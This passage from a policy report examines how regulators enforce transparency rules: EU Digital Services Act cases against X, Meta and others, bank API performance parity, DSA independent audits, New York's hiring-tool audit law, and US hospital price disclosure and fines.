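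A committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the decision by subpoena and published it, with inconsistent redactions, in January 2026. Until then, other platforms had no detailed account of how the Commission interprets Articles 39 and 40. Marsh and Seiling point out that the Commission must publish a version itself but had not yet done so. An enforcer that wants one case to correct the behavior of a whole industry should publish its reasons within weeks.

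In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its violations of the Digital Services Act. X promised faster and better search, more information on each ad, a working API, quicker and free access for researchers, and permission for them to scrape, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The new filters will cover the content of ads, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

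The Commission had to consult the national regulators on the European Board for Digital Services, who considered the changes only partially adequate and the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. By that deadline, the duty will have applied for more than three years and four months.

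In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the decision, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The decision stays in force during such a challenge unless the court suspends it.

The case also prompted the guidance that X had complained was missing. On 4 November 2026 the Commission invited comments on technical guidelines for advertising archives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). Better archives may still not tell the public enough, because a searchable list of ads helps outsiders find bad ones but can't show how many the platform stopped. A study published by the Commission, *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), concluded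 that the DSA had so far failed to increase transparency about how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from causing harm.

### TikTok, AliExpress and Meta

TikTok avoided a fine over its archive by offering changes. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the archive lacked necessary information on what ads contained, who was targeted and who paid. On 5 December 2025, the day it fined X, the Commission made TikTok's promises binding. TikTok undertook to show each ad in full as users saw it, including links, and to update the archive within 24 hours. It also promised to publish advertisers' targeting choices and add search filters. The deadlines range from two to twelve months.

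AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, also settled. In June 2025 the Commission made its commitments binding, including some on advertising transparency and data access for researchers. The same day it preliminarily found that AliExpress had not done enough against illegal products.

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool it owned that let thousands of civil society groups follow public posts on social media. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to researchers at academic and non-profit institutions who pass an application process, which shuts out most newsrooms. The Commission had opened proceedings against Meta that April, partly because Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle shortly before the European elections without an adequate replacement.

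In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had burdensome procedures for requesting public data, which often left researchers with partial or unreliable results. Meta's commitments that became binding in November 2026 cover reporting and appeals, not researcher access.

CrowdTangle was voluntary, so Meta was free to close it. Twitter's research API was also voluntary before Article 40 applied. Drafters can prevent gaps in access by requiring a firm to keep an existing research tool open until its replacement passes a test. Firms may hesitate to build voluntary tools that they can't easily close, so the duty should last only for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

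### Access to internal data

Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data under Article 40(4), following detailed rules that the Commission adopted in a delegated act in July 2025. Researchers apply through a central portal, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, normally within 80 working days, whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides whether to accept the changes.

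This means the platform no longer judges who is eligible, which was the stage X handled worst. But researchers wait about four months, too long to study an election campaign while it is under way. The act also requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, since researchers can't ask for records they don't know about. The overviews help only to the extent that they are complete, which outsiders can hardly check. The question of who decides on access also arises for outside evaluators of AI models.

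### Leaving the market

Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with a regulation that requires advertisers and platforms to disclose who paid for an ad, how much, and how they chose its audience. The regulation also restricts targeting that uses personal data.

Google had announced its decision in November 2024, saying that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably at scale, that it lacked dependable data on local elections across 27 countries, and that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. A Meta representative told a European Parliament committee that the targeting limits would keep advertisers from reaching their intended audiences, that extra consent requests would confuse users, and that the definition was ambiguous. Ašmane and McNamee think Meta simply did not want to ask every European user for clear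 permission to use their data for political advertising.

The objection to the definition is partly valid. It can be unclear whether an ad about farm subsidies, for example, is political, and a platform must make such decisions for millions of ads. But a ban requires the same decisions, since the platform has to recognise the ads it refuses. Google relies on advertisers to declare political ads, so an advertiser who doesn't declare them can avoid both the ban and the disclosure. The difficulty of classifying future ads also doesn't justify deleting records of past ads, which Google had already classified and published.

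Legislators can't force a firm to sell political ads, but they can require it to keep its archive open for a set number of years, or to give a copy to a public body before closing it. The Commission opened a public pilot archive for online political ads on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). It is designed to record the sponsor, the amounts spent and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. Platforms can't delete it by leaving the market. But use is voluntary during the pilot, and the archive can't contain ads that nobody declares to be political.

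### What open banking did differently

EU banks had a stronger motive than X to run a poor API, because many of the firms that would use it compete with them. Since 2018, the second Payment Services Directive has required banks to let licensed outside firms read a customer's account and start payments if the customer agrees. Some of these firms had previously logged in with the customer's password and copied the page. Technical standards that applied from September 2019 let banks replace that practice with an API, and included rules meant to stop banks from degrading the API.

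Under the standards, the API must be as available and perform as well as the bank's own online banking. This requirement, called performance parity, applies the principle of the French cookie rule to speed and uptime. Banks must publish quarterly statistics for both the API and their online banking so that anyone can compare them. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates EU bank supervisors, call for figures on daily uptime, downtime, response times and error rates.

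Banks must also provide a fallback channel. If five requests in a row each go unanswered for 30 seconds, the API may be presumed down, and outside firms may use the customer website until it works again. A national regulator can exempt a bank from the fallback if its API has passed testing and been widely used for at least three months. The regulator must withdraw the exemption if the API falls short for more than two weeks in a row. The standards also list practices that can count as forbidden obstacles, such as requiring extra registrations or rechecking the customer's consent.

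These provisions produced mixed results. Banks still added steps for customers who used outside firms, and in June 2020 the EBA issued an opinion explaining which of these steps were unlawful. In February 2021 the EBA had to press national regulators to enforce that opinion. The Commission's 2023 review concluded that open banking still worked imperfectly, and outside firms complained of poor interfaces. The Commission proposed to keep performance parity, write a longer list of forbidden obstacles into law, and in most cases drop the duty to maintain a permanent fallback, since running two channels is costly. The European Parliament and EU governments reached a provisional deal on the new rules in November 2025.

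The provisions all took effect together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. But regulators kept the parity rule and expanded the list of obstacles, which suggests they found both useful. The five-request threshold also settles in advance the kind of dispute that took the Commission years with X, which claimed it had fixed its API while outsiders kept receiving errors.

Open banking's parity requirement transfers well to advertising archives. Platforms sell ads through dashboards that let advertisers filter and sort their campaigns, and a rule could require an archive to match the dashboard's speed and uptime. Eligible researchers' right to scrape already resembles the banks' fallback, but it is weaker because no threshold triggers it and the platform can block the researcher first. Open banking also had paying companies that monitored the APIs daily and complained when they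 failed. Researchers rarely have the money for that, so a disclosure rule needs a regulator that runs the tests itself.

### A test script for an API

The test needs a few hundred volunteers, a simple program and several research teams. The pass marks should be set before it starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

1. *Completeness.* Ask volunteers in at least two countries to install a browser extension that records the ads they see, without recording other people's posts. Draw 400 ads at random and look each one up after a day, a month and eleven months. Completeness is the number found divided by 400, with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points if few ads share an advertiser. Count separately how many records include the content, the payer and the targeting, because a record can exist and still be useless.
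2. *Latency.* Run the same 50 searches through the web page and the API, including some that should return nothing. Note the median time and the slowest 5%, and compare them with the platform's own advertising dashboard. If an empty result takes exactly as long as a large one, suspect a built-in delay.
3. *Error rate.* Open a new account, follow the published instructions exactly and send one valid request every ten minutes for 30 days. That makes 4,320 requests, and the error rate is the share that fail. When a request fails, repeat it at once, and record an outage after five failures in a row. Send the platform each error message in writing and keep the date as proof of notice.
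4. *Time to approval.* Have a university team, a non-profit, an unaffiliated researcher and a team outside the EU apply in the same week with genuine, similar projects. Count the days until each first downloads data, because an approval email is worth little if the access key fails. Record every extra question, the reasons for any refusal, and the quota granted as a share of the quota requested. If only some of the teams get through, compare their answers on data security first, since that is the one difference that could justify the result.

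## Independent audits

The API test in the last section takes money and months of work that outside researchers can rarely spare. Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, "at their own expense" (quoted in Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?*, 2025).

### How an audit works

A supplementary European Commission regulation sets out the procedure, which Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes in detail.

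1. *Appointment.* The platform chooses the auditor and signs a contract on scope, access and timetable. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, charge a fee that depends on the result, or serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
2. *Scope.* The auditor checks every duty in the DSA's chapter on platform obligations, from transparency reports to the advertising archive, and any voluntary code the platform has signed.
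3. *Access.* The platform must open its data, documents, computer systems, premises and staff to the auditor. It may not interfere with the choice of samples.
4. *Assurance.* The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute degree of certainty that the platform complies. A weaker standard, "limited assurance", would only require the auditor to state that no evidence of a serious error had turned up.
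5. *Opinion.* For each duty the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why.
6. *Response.* If the opinion is anything but positive, the platform has one month to report how it will carry out the recommendations. It may choose other measures if it justifies them.

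The regulation doesn't specify how to test compliance with a duty or how large an error must be to matter. During the public consultation, the big audit firms objected that setting their own criteria would make reports harder to compare and could undermine their independence.

### Results of the first two rounds

Zornetta analysed the first nineteen reports, which platforms published in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote all but two of them. Only Wikipedia's report contained no substantive criticism. Zornetta's counts differ widely when grouped by auditor.

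| Auditor | Services audited | Complies | Partly complies | Does not comply | Inconclusive | Share that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple, Google, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat | 583 | 33 | 4 | 0 | 94% |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | 169 | 22 | 22 | 55 | 63% |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | 162 | 38 | 4 | 0 | 79% |
| FTI Consulting | X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 87% |
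| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The totals are approximate, because Zornetta's table of transparency duties lists a failure at Zalando that is missing from the overall count. Booking.com accounts for 30 of Deloitte's 55 inconclusive verdicts, and its records may have been worse than other companies'. Even without Booking.com, Deloitte lacked sufficient evidence for 25 of 188 verdicts, while EY lacked it for none of 620. No platform had two auditors in the same round, so nobody can separate the auditor's strictness from the platform's conduct, though it is hard to believe that all of EY's clients kept perfect records.

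The table omits 53 cases in which EY and KPMG gave no verdict on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or AliExpress because the Commission was already investigating compliance with the same duties. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, by the DSA Observatory, a research group in Amsterdam, calls such gaps illegitimate. They leave the public without an audit opinion on the points where the Commission is most suspicious.

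Seven of the nineteen services fell short on the basic transparency report. X left out the error rates of its moderation software. Booking.com gave wrong totals for the government orders it had received. Deloitte recalculated Zalando's figures from the company's internal data and got different numbers. Deloitte couldn't reach a verdict on LinkedIn's report because the company had no list of the steps and systems that produced it.

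Of the 17 services that must file statements of reasons, ten passed, four complied in part and Booking.com failed. The auditor gave no verdict on Facebook and Instagram. Booking.com phased in its filing function, finishing in April 2024, and did not send some statements to either users or the Commission. A software bug stopped Apple from sending some of its statements. YouTube missed its own four-day target for 14% of its statements.

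Most auditors did not compare the transparency reports with the Transparency Database, so they missed inconsistencies that researchers found using public data. For example, FTI concluded that X had met its filing duty even though, as described earlier, X's report contradicted its database entries on automated moderation.

In the second round, for 2024/25, transparency reporting remained a recurring problem, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*. The worst results were for Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this in 43% of reports and a positive one with comments in another 19%. These figures are evidence that paid auditors don't always pass their clients.

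### The feed that kept resetting

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that does not use profiling. Article 27(3) requires a "directly and easily accessible" control that lets users choose their preferred version at any time. Meta offered a chronological feed, but it lasted only until the user reopened the app.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Checkbox* that EY concluded both Facebook and Instagram met the accessibility requirement, and that the two audit reports were nearly identical. Ašmane and McNamee add that in the Facebook report, EY objected only to the lack of a non-profiled option in Facebook Dating and did not treat the need to choose again every time as a problem.

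On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court held that Meta had breached both articles (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The judges reasoned that moving to another part of the app is not a deliberate decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly wears them down. They ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice and make the control easier to find, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

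The comparison with the audit is imperfect because EY examined the period from August 2023 to June 2024, while the court judged the apps of 2025. The court's ruling was also provisional, and the Commission had issued no guidance on the question. But if the feed already reset itself in 2024, an auditor would have seen the problem within a minute by choosing the chronological version, closing the app and reopening it.

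Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and six days after an extended deadline. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Penalties would have reached the old limit after 50 days, on 19 February, so if the delay for the 4% counts as a breach, Meta could have left those users waiting after that date without further penalties. The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's complaints, finding that Instagram users can understand the small arrow that opens a menu of feeds.

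Meta dropped its challenge to the finding of a breach before the appeal hearing, but it still plans to contest the finding in full proceedings. It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. After months of testing, Bits of Freedom reported in August in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") that Meta now appears to follow all the orders. The group still disputes whether Meta met the deadlines. Meta changed the apps only for Dutch users, and the Irish regulator has opened its own investigation, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*.

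There was a similar contradiction over X. Zornetta notes that FTI, after reviewing X's internal processes, judged that X gave researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, and later fined X for not providing that access.

### Why auditors missed these problems

*The audited firm helped set the benchmark.* *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) reports that EY, in its Facebook report, wrote that many duties needed the provider's own definitions of ambiguous terms. Facebook defined "directly and easily accessible" as having "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points", which covers reaching the control but not how long the choice lasts. Pinterest's stricter definition required a pop-up and access with one click. A platform that sets itself a strict standard can do worse in an audit. YouTube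 got a qualified result for missing its four-day target, while TikTok, whose average filing delay had peaked at eight days in 2023, passed.

*Auditors checked that a feature existed.* Most of them followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of non-financial information. Solarova and colleagues trace the standard's methods to financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow. Feeds, however, change constantly, and Meta shows different versions of the same screen to different users, which made even Bits of Freedom's daily use of the apps hard to interpret. YouTube's auditor showed that better tests are possible by comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings, whereas Facebook's auditor seems to have worked mainly from documents.

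A transparency feature can exist and still misinform people. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

*Auditors had limited access or time.* X declined a live discussion of its moderators' qualifications and language skills, and FTI marked it non-compliant on that duty. FTI also lacked the resources to run its planned tests of X's recommender system. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's auditor gave "no conclusion" on whether the company had kept the documents behind its risk assessments, because it could not verify that they existed. Auditors of other platforms consistently passed them on this easily checked duty.

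*The client chooses and pays.* Many of the audit firms already did business with the platforms they examined, and few firms have the required expertise. The DSA reports can't show how much this influenced the results, since every platform chose its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers better evidence, from a field experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

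Auditors can fairly say in their defence that legislators gave them vague terms, demanded a high level of certainty and provided no agreed tests. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok got a worse result because its auditor, KPMG, admitted that it could not tell whether the feed controls had worked throughout the period. Platforms whose auditors made firmer claims with little supporting evidence did better. The sample was only four reports, but an auditor would notice the incentive to sound more certain.

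Audits have also led to corrections. Meta (2024) counted five adverse findings across Facebook and Instagram and said it had fixed two, by adding the missing option to Facebook Dating and explaining in its Ad Library why it had taken down certain ads. It was still working on the other three, which concerned its transparency reports.

### New York: the employer decides whether the law applies

The European Commission designates by name the very large platforms that must have a DSA audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, leaves each firm to decide whether it needs an audit. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

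The auditor's main task is to calculate and compare selection rates. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. The auditor does the same for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.7 as long as it publishes the number. But US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so publishing a low one could invite a lawsuit.

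The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters consider the score alongside a CV and an interview, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't see how much weight the recruiters give the score.

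For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, since some used no automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

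The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that the city's helpline misdirected 75% of test calls about such software. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, but could not confirm them because they also had to rely on what employers chose to publish.

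The penalties are small too, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a poor ratio may reasonably decide that risking the fine costs less than publishing the ratio. A drafter can remove that option by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement that lists the hiring software it uses and explains why any tool falls outside the law. A false statement would then be a violation, which an inspector could prove from the employer's purchase records.

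### Conditions associated with useful findings

The most informative DSA findings came from duties with a number or a list that an auditor could check. Deloitte needed Zalando's raw data to recalculate the company's figures, but hardly had to judge what the law meant. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that all eight platforms it compared passed on the duty to let influencers declare advertising, even though their auditors had understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. The link between checkable duties and informative findings is only an association, based on nineteen reports and five auditors, and failures may also be easiest to admit on duties that are easily counted.

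Precise metrics don't make an audit useful if the firm controls its scope. New York gave auditors a precise formula, but most employers published no results. A broad audit also fails if the auditor never uses the product. For interfaces, a rule should require auditors to test ordinary accounts over several weeks, including after the user closes the app. It should also require them to compare the firm's disclosures with each other and with published outside research. Such a comparison would have quickly revealed the automated decisions missing from X's disclosures.

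The regulator should write the benchmarks, or at least publish the firm's proposed benchmarks before the audit starts so that critics can object. It should also treat missing records as a failure after one warning. Otherwise a firm like LinkedIn, which couldn't document how it produced its figures, gets a milder verdict than one whose figures an auditor checked and found wrong.

To stop firms from choosing their own auditors, a rule can have the regulator assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on the audited firms. The drawback is a shortage of qualified auditors. The shortage would be worse for the outside audits that AI companies have promised, because few people outside the developers know how to test frontier models. Until there are enough auditors, the regulator could take the cheaper step of repeating a random sample of each auditor's tests and publishing the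 results, so that auditors as well as platforms risk being found wrong.

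## Rewriting a rule after firms adapt: hospital prices in the United States

A regulator can change a rule when firms find a way round it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, has revised its hospital price rule, or how it enforces the rule, almost every year since 2021.

The rule requires each hospital to post a machine-readable file with five prices for everything it sells: the list price, the cash price, the price negotiated with each insurance plan, and the lowest and highest negotiated prices. The hospital must also show patients prices for at least 300 "shoppable" services that they can book in advance, such as colonoscopies, or offer an online tool that estimates their bill. Hospitals had kept their negotiated prices secret. CMS hoped that an insurer that saw a rival paying less for the same operation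 would press for the same price, according to *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a review by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress.

### Hidden files and a $300 fine

The first version of the rule demanded easy access "without barriers", but it let each hospital choose the format and capped the fine at $300 a day, or $109,500 a year, whatever the hospital's size. *New Investigative Reporting Shows Hospitals Hiding Prices in More Ways Than One*, by the campaign group PatientRightsAdvocate.org (PRA), cites a *Health Affairs* study that found two thirds of large hospitals did not comply. Many hospitals posted only list prices, which few patients or insurers pay. McGinty and colleagues reported that officials who run New Jersey's health plan for public employees suspended a project to compare their rates with other plans' rates because the data were too poor.

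CMS first dealt with code that kept hospitals' price pages out of search engines, the same method that Californian data brokers later used on their deletion pages. Since January 2022 the rule has expressly prohibited barriers to automated searches and direct downloads. Nobody measured how many barriers the ban removed. GAO interviewed 16 organisations that use the data or study its use, and many still complained that files were hard to find. One said some hospitals required a password, though it may have been recalling the rule's first year, before the ban.

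In the same month, CMS tied the maximum fine to the number of beds. The cap is still $300 a day for hospitals with up to 30 beds, but it is now $10 per bed per day for those with 31 to 550 beds and $5,500 a day, or about $2 million a year, for larger ones. Under the old cap, a large hospital could have kept its contracts secret for about $110,000 a year.

CMS officials estimated that full compliance rose from 27% in February 2021 to 70% in November 2022. The ban and the higher fines took effect together between those dates, and CMS was also sending letters, so nobody can credit the rise to any one of them. CMS had issued few fines by then. By mid-July 2021 it had sent about 165 warnings and fined nobody, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS holding off on hospital price disclosure penalties*. It issued its first two fines in June 2022.

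Hospitals could still delay complying. CMS gave them 90 days to respond to a warning before it asked for a corrective action plan, and the cases it opened in 2021 took 357 days on average to close. In April 2023 it announced automatic fines for hospitals that missed the deadlines for their plans, and it stopped sending warnings to hospitals that had posted nothing, according to the American Hospital Association's (AHA) *CMS announces changes to hospital price transparency enforcement process* (2023). CMS issued ten fines in the following five months. Cases opened in 2023 closed in 153 days on average, but that average understates how long cases took because GAO could count only those closed by May 2024, which leaves out the slowest recent ones.

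### Files that software could not compare

Many of the files that hospitals posted were hard to use. Some listed prices in columns and others in rows. Some lacked billing codes, and others repeated so much data that they failed to download. GAO's interviewees also described blank cells, cells marked "n/a" and knee replacements priced at over $1 million. Carelessness could explain most of these problems, but the most common gap in posted files was in negotiated prices, which hospitals had most reason to hide. These were wholly or partly missing in 35% of the closed enforcement cases that GAO analysed.

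CMS responded in 2024 by specifying where and how hospitals must post their prices. Each hospital had to put a link labelled "Price Transparency" at the foot of its home page, and a small text file in a standard place on its site that software could use to find the prices. These requirements addressed layouts like UPMC's, where the price lists could be seven clicks away. From July 2024 hospitals had to use CMS's template, and CMS offered a free tool for checking a file against it. Hospitals also had to affirm that their data were complete and accurate. This was meant to clarify blank cells, which could previously mean either a missing price or a service the hospital didn't offer.

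The share of hospitals that PRA rated fully compliant then fell from 34.5% of 2,000 hospitals in its early 2024 report to 21.1% in its report later that year. The drop probably happened because the template gave hospitals new ways to fail PRA's test, not because they had become more secretive. A regulator that amends a rule should keep scoring firms against the old version for a while, so that it can tell whether a drop in compliance comes from a stricter test or worse conduct.

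By September 2026 the rate had risen to 49%, according to PRA's *New Report* (2026). PRA attributes the rise largely to CMS's detailed file specifications, webinars and published answers to questions. PRA has long campaigned for tougher enforcement, so its claim that guidance helped is more believable than the same claim from CMS would be.

The affirmation had less effect. CMS officials told GAO that they did not routinely check whether files covered every service and plan or listed the right prices, and that they had never fined a hospital for inaccurate data. GAO suggested checking a random sample of hospitals, or comparing their files with the negotiated prices that insurers have had to publish since 2022.

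### Formulas in place of prices

Many contracts set the insurer's payment as a percentage of the hospital's charges. A file that lists "62% of charges" is accurate, but nobody can work out from it what an operation will cost. From January 2025, hospitals had to add an estimate, the average amount the insurer's plan had paid them for the service.

CMS's *CY 2026 OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) amended the requirements for 2026, replacing the average with the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the number of payments behind them. If an insurer paid $10,000 for an operation nine times and $110,000 once, after complications, the average is $20,000, which the insurer never paid. The median is $10,000, and the count of ten shows that the figures rest on little data. Hospitals must use the 12 to 15 months of payment records before publication, so they can't pick a convenient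 period.

A stronger attestation replaced the affirmation. The hospital must now state that, to the best of its knowledge, the file is "true, accurate, and complete" and gives a dollar price wherever one exists. Where a formula applies, the file must include what the public needs to calculate the price. The file must also name the chief executive, president or senior official responsible for the data. That official has a reason to question the staff who prepared the file, but nobody has measured this effect, and attesting carries little risk while CMS doesn't compare files with contracts.

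CMS waited until 1 April 2026 to enforce these changes, a three-month grace period, compared with a year under the AI Act. By early June it had sent letters to 519 hospitals, in every state except Alaska (Forvis Mazars, 2026). Such counts overstate how many hospitals are concealing prices. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which received a letter, told the Associated Press (*Hospitals warned to provide more price information or face fines*, 2026) that its fault was "a minor formatting issue involving a date field", which it quickly corrected.

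Prices in the new files are still hard to compare. PRA found that only 18% of hospitals gave dollar prices for at least half of their items, and that most of the formulas it reviewed lacked the information needed to use them. In *First Look at New Hospital Price Transparency Provisions*, Claxton, Cotter and colleagues examined rates for two common types of admission in several local markets. They found the instructions clearer than before, but hospitals enter final prices in the same field as base rates, which a later adjustment can change. Readers can tell the two apart only by reading free-text notes, which is manageable for a few rates but very hard for thousands.

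In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned two dozen hospital systems that incomplete or misleading price disclosures could violate consumer protection law, as Hughes (2026) reported in *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals*. In July a Senate committee approved, by 21 votes to 1, a bill that would require dollar prices by statute and extend the duty to laboratories and imaging centres.

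CMS could amend the rule this often because it makes the changes in a payment rule that it issues every year. It again asked for comments on price transparency in its July 2026 proposal, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A drafter can copy this method by putting the technical details in an annex that the regulator must review on a fixed date. The drawbacks are that every revision makes honest hospitals rebuild their files too, and that revisions can be slow. The ban on search-blocking code took effect about nine months after the press exposed the practice, but the template arrived three and a half years after the duty began.

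### Why the compliance rates disagree

*Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* (2024), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), checked a random sample of 100 hospitals. Of these, 37 did not comply. The machine-readable file was the problem at 34 hospitals and the list for patients at 14, including 11 that failed on both. The sample overrepresented some groups of hospitals. After correcting for that, HHS OIG estimated that 46% of the 5,879 hospitals under the rule did not comply.

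| Who counted | When | Which hospitals | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS officials | February 2021 | National estimate | 27% |
| CMS officials | November 2022 | National estimate | 70% |
| PRA | February 2023 | 2,000 reviewed | 24.5% |
| HHS OIG | Published November 2024 | Random sample of 100 | 54% |
| PRA | Late 2024 | 2,000 reviewed | 21.1% |
| PRA | September 2026 | 2,000 reviewed | 49% |
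| GAO, from CMS case files | 2021–2023 | 1,746, chosen mainly after complaints | 26% |

CMS's 70% and PRA's 24.5% compliance figures are only three months apart. According to Axios' *A quarter of hospitals in full compliance with transparency rule* (2023), PRA classed just 5.8% of hospitals as wholly non-compliant. The remaining 70% or so had partly complied. PRA counted all of these as failing, while CMS, whose reviewers mostly checked that the required elements were present, must have passed many of them. The AHA cited CMS's figure to accuse PRA of misrepresenting hospitals' compliance, but both figures can be right.

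GAO's 26% is also low because CMS mainly reviewed hospitals that people had complained about, so the figure doesn't represent hospitals in general. HHS OIG's estimate is the best guide to the national rate for the period it covered, because the sample was random and the auditors had no stake in the result. With a sample of 100 hospitals, though, it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Hospitals' objections and the use of the prices

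The AHA told CMS that the current rules add "excessive costs, confusion and workforce burden" and that CMS should streamline the requirements on hospitals and insurers together. Hospitals' and insurers' files do both contain negotiated prices, but that duplication makes GAO's cross-check possible.

The AHA also argues that a single service may have no negotiated price of its own, because the insurer pays one sum for a bundle. In that case, a blank cell is correct. *Setting the Record Straight*, from the hospital consultancy Cleverley + Associates, similarly argues that PRA misreads the rule when it expects dollar amounts from contracts that set payment in other ways. These arguments weaken PRA's 18% as a measure of evasion, but they don't excuse the hospitals that posted no negotiated prices at all.

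Small hospitals deserve more sympathy. HHS OIG recommended that CMS offer training designed for them and define "shoppable services" more clearly, and CMS had done both by the end of 2025.

Patients rarely consult the prices, according to many of GAO's interviewees and two studies. People tend to follow their doctor's referral, and an insured patient who pays a fixed charge saves nothing by choosing a cheaper hospital. Some patients have used the data to contest large bills.

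Insurers and employers have occasionally used the files. Some plans found that they paid much more than others and cited the difference in negotiations. One employer compared a hospital's prices with its own claims and sued the company that ran its health plan, alleging that the company had kept discounts for itself. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected greater price transparency to bring only "very small" price reductions, because high prices stem mainly from providers' market power. GAO held its interviews before the template existed, so use may have grown since. Still, the file for software has shown more promise than the list for patients, and a drafter should find out who will use a disclosure before choosing its form.

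### When a fine deters

If a regulator imposes a fine F with probability p, the fine deters a firm only when p × F exceeds G, the firm's gain from withholding. G includes any negotiating advantage from secrecy and the money the firm saves by not building the file.

For a hospital with more than 550 beds, the fine is $5,500 a day, so F is $2,007,500 for a full year. HHS OIG's estimate implies about 2,700 non-compliant hospitals. CMS fined 12 hospitals in 2023, the most in any year listed in its *Enforcement Actions*, so p was about 0.44% and p × F about $8,900. If the hospital collected $500 million a year from private insurers and secrecy protected 0.1% of that (both figures are invented), G would be $500,000. To deter this hospital, p would have to exceed 25%, or about 670 fines a year.

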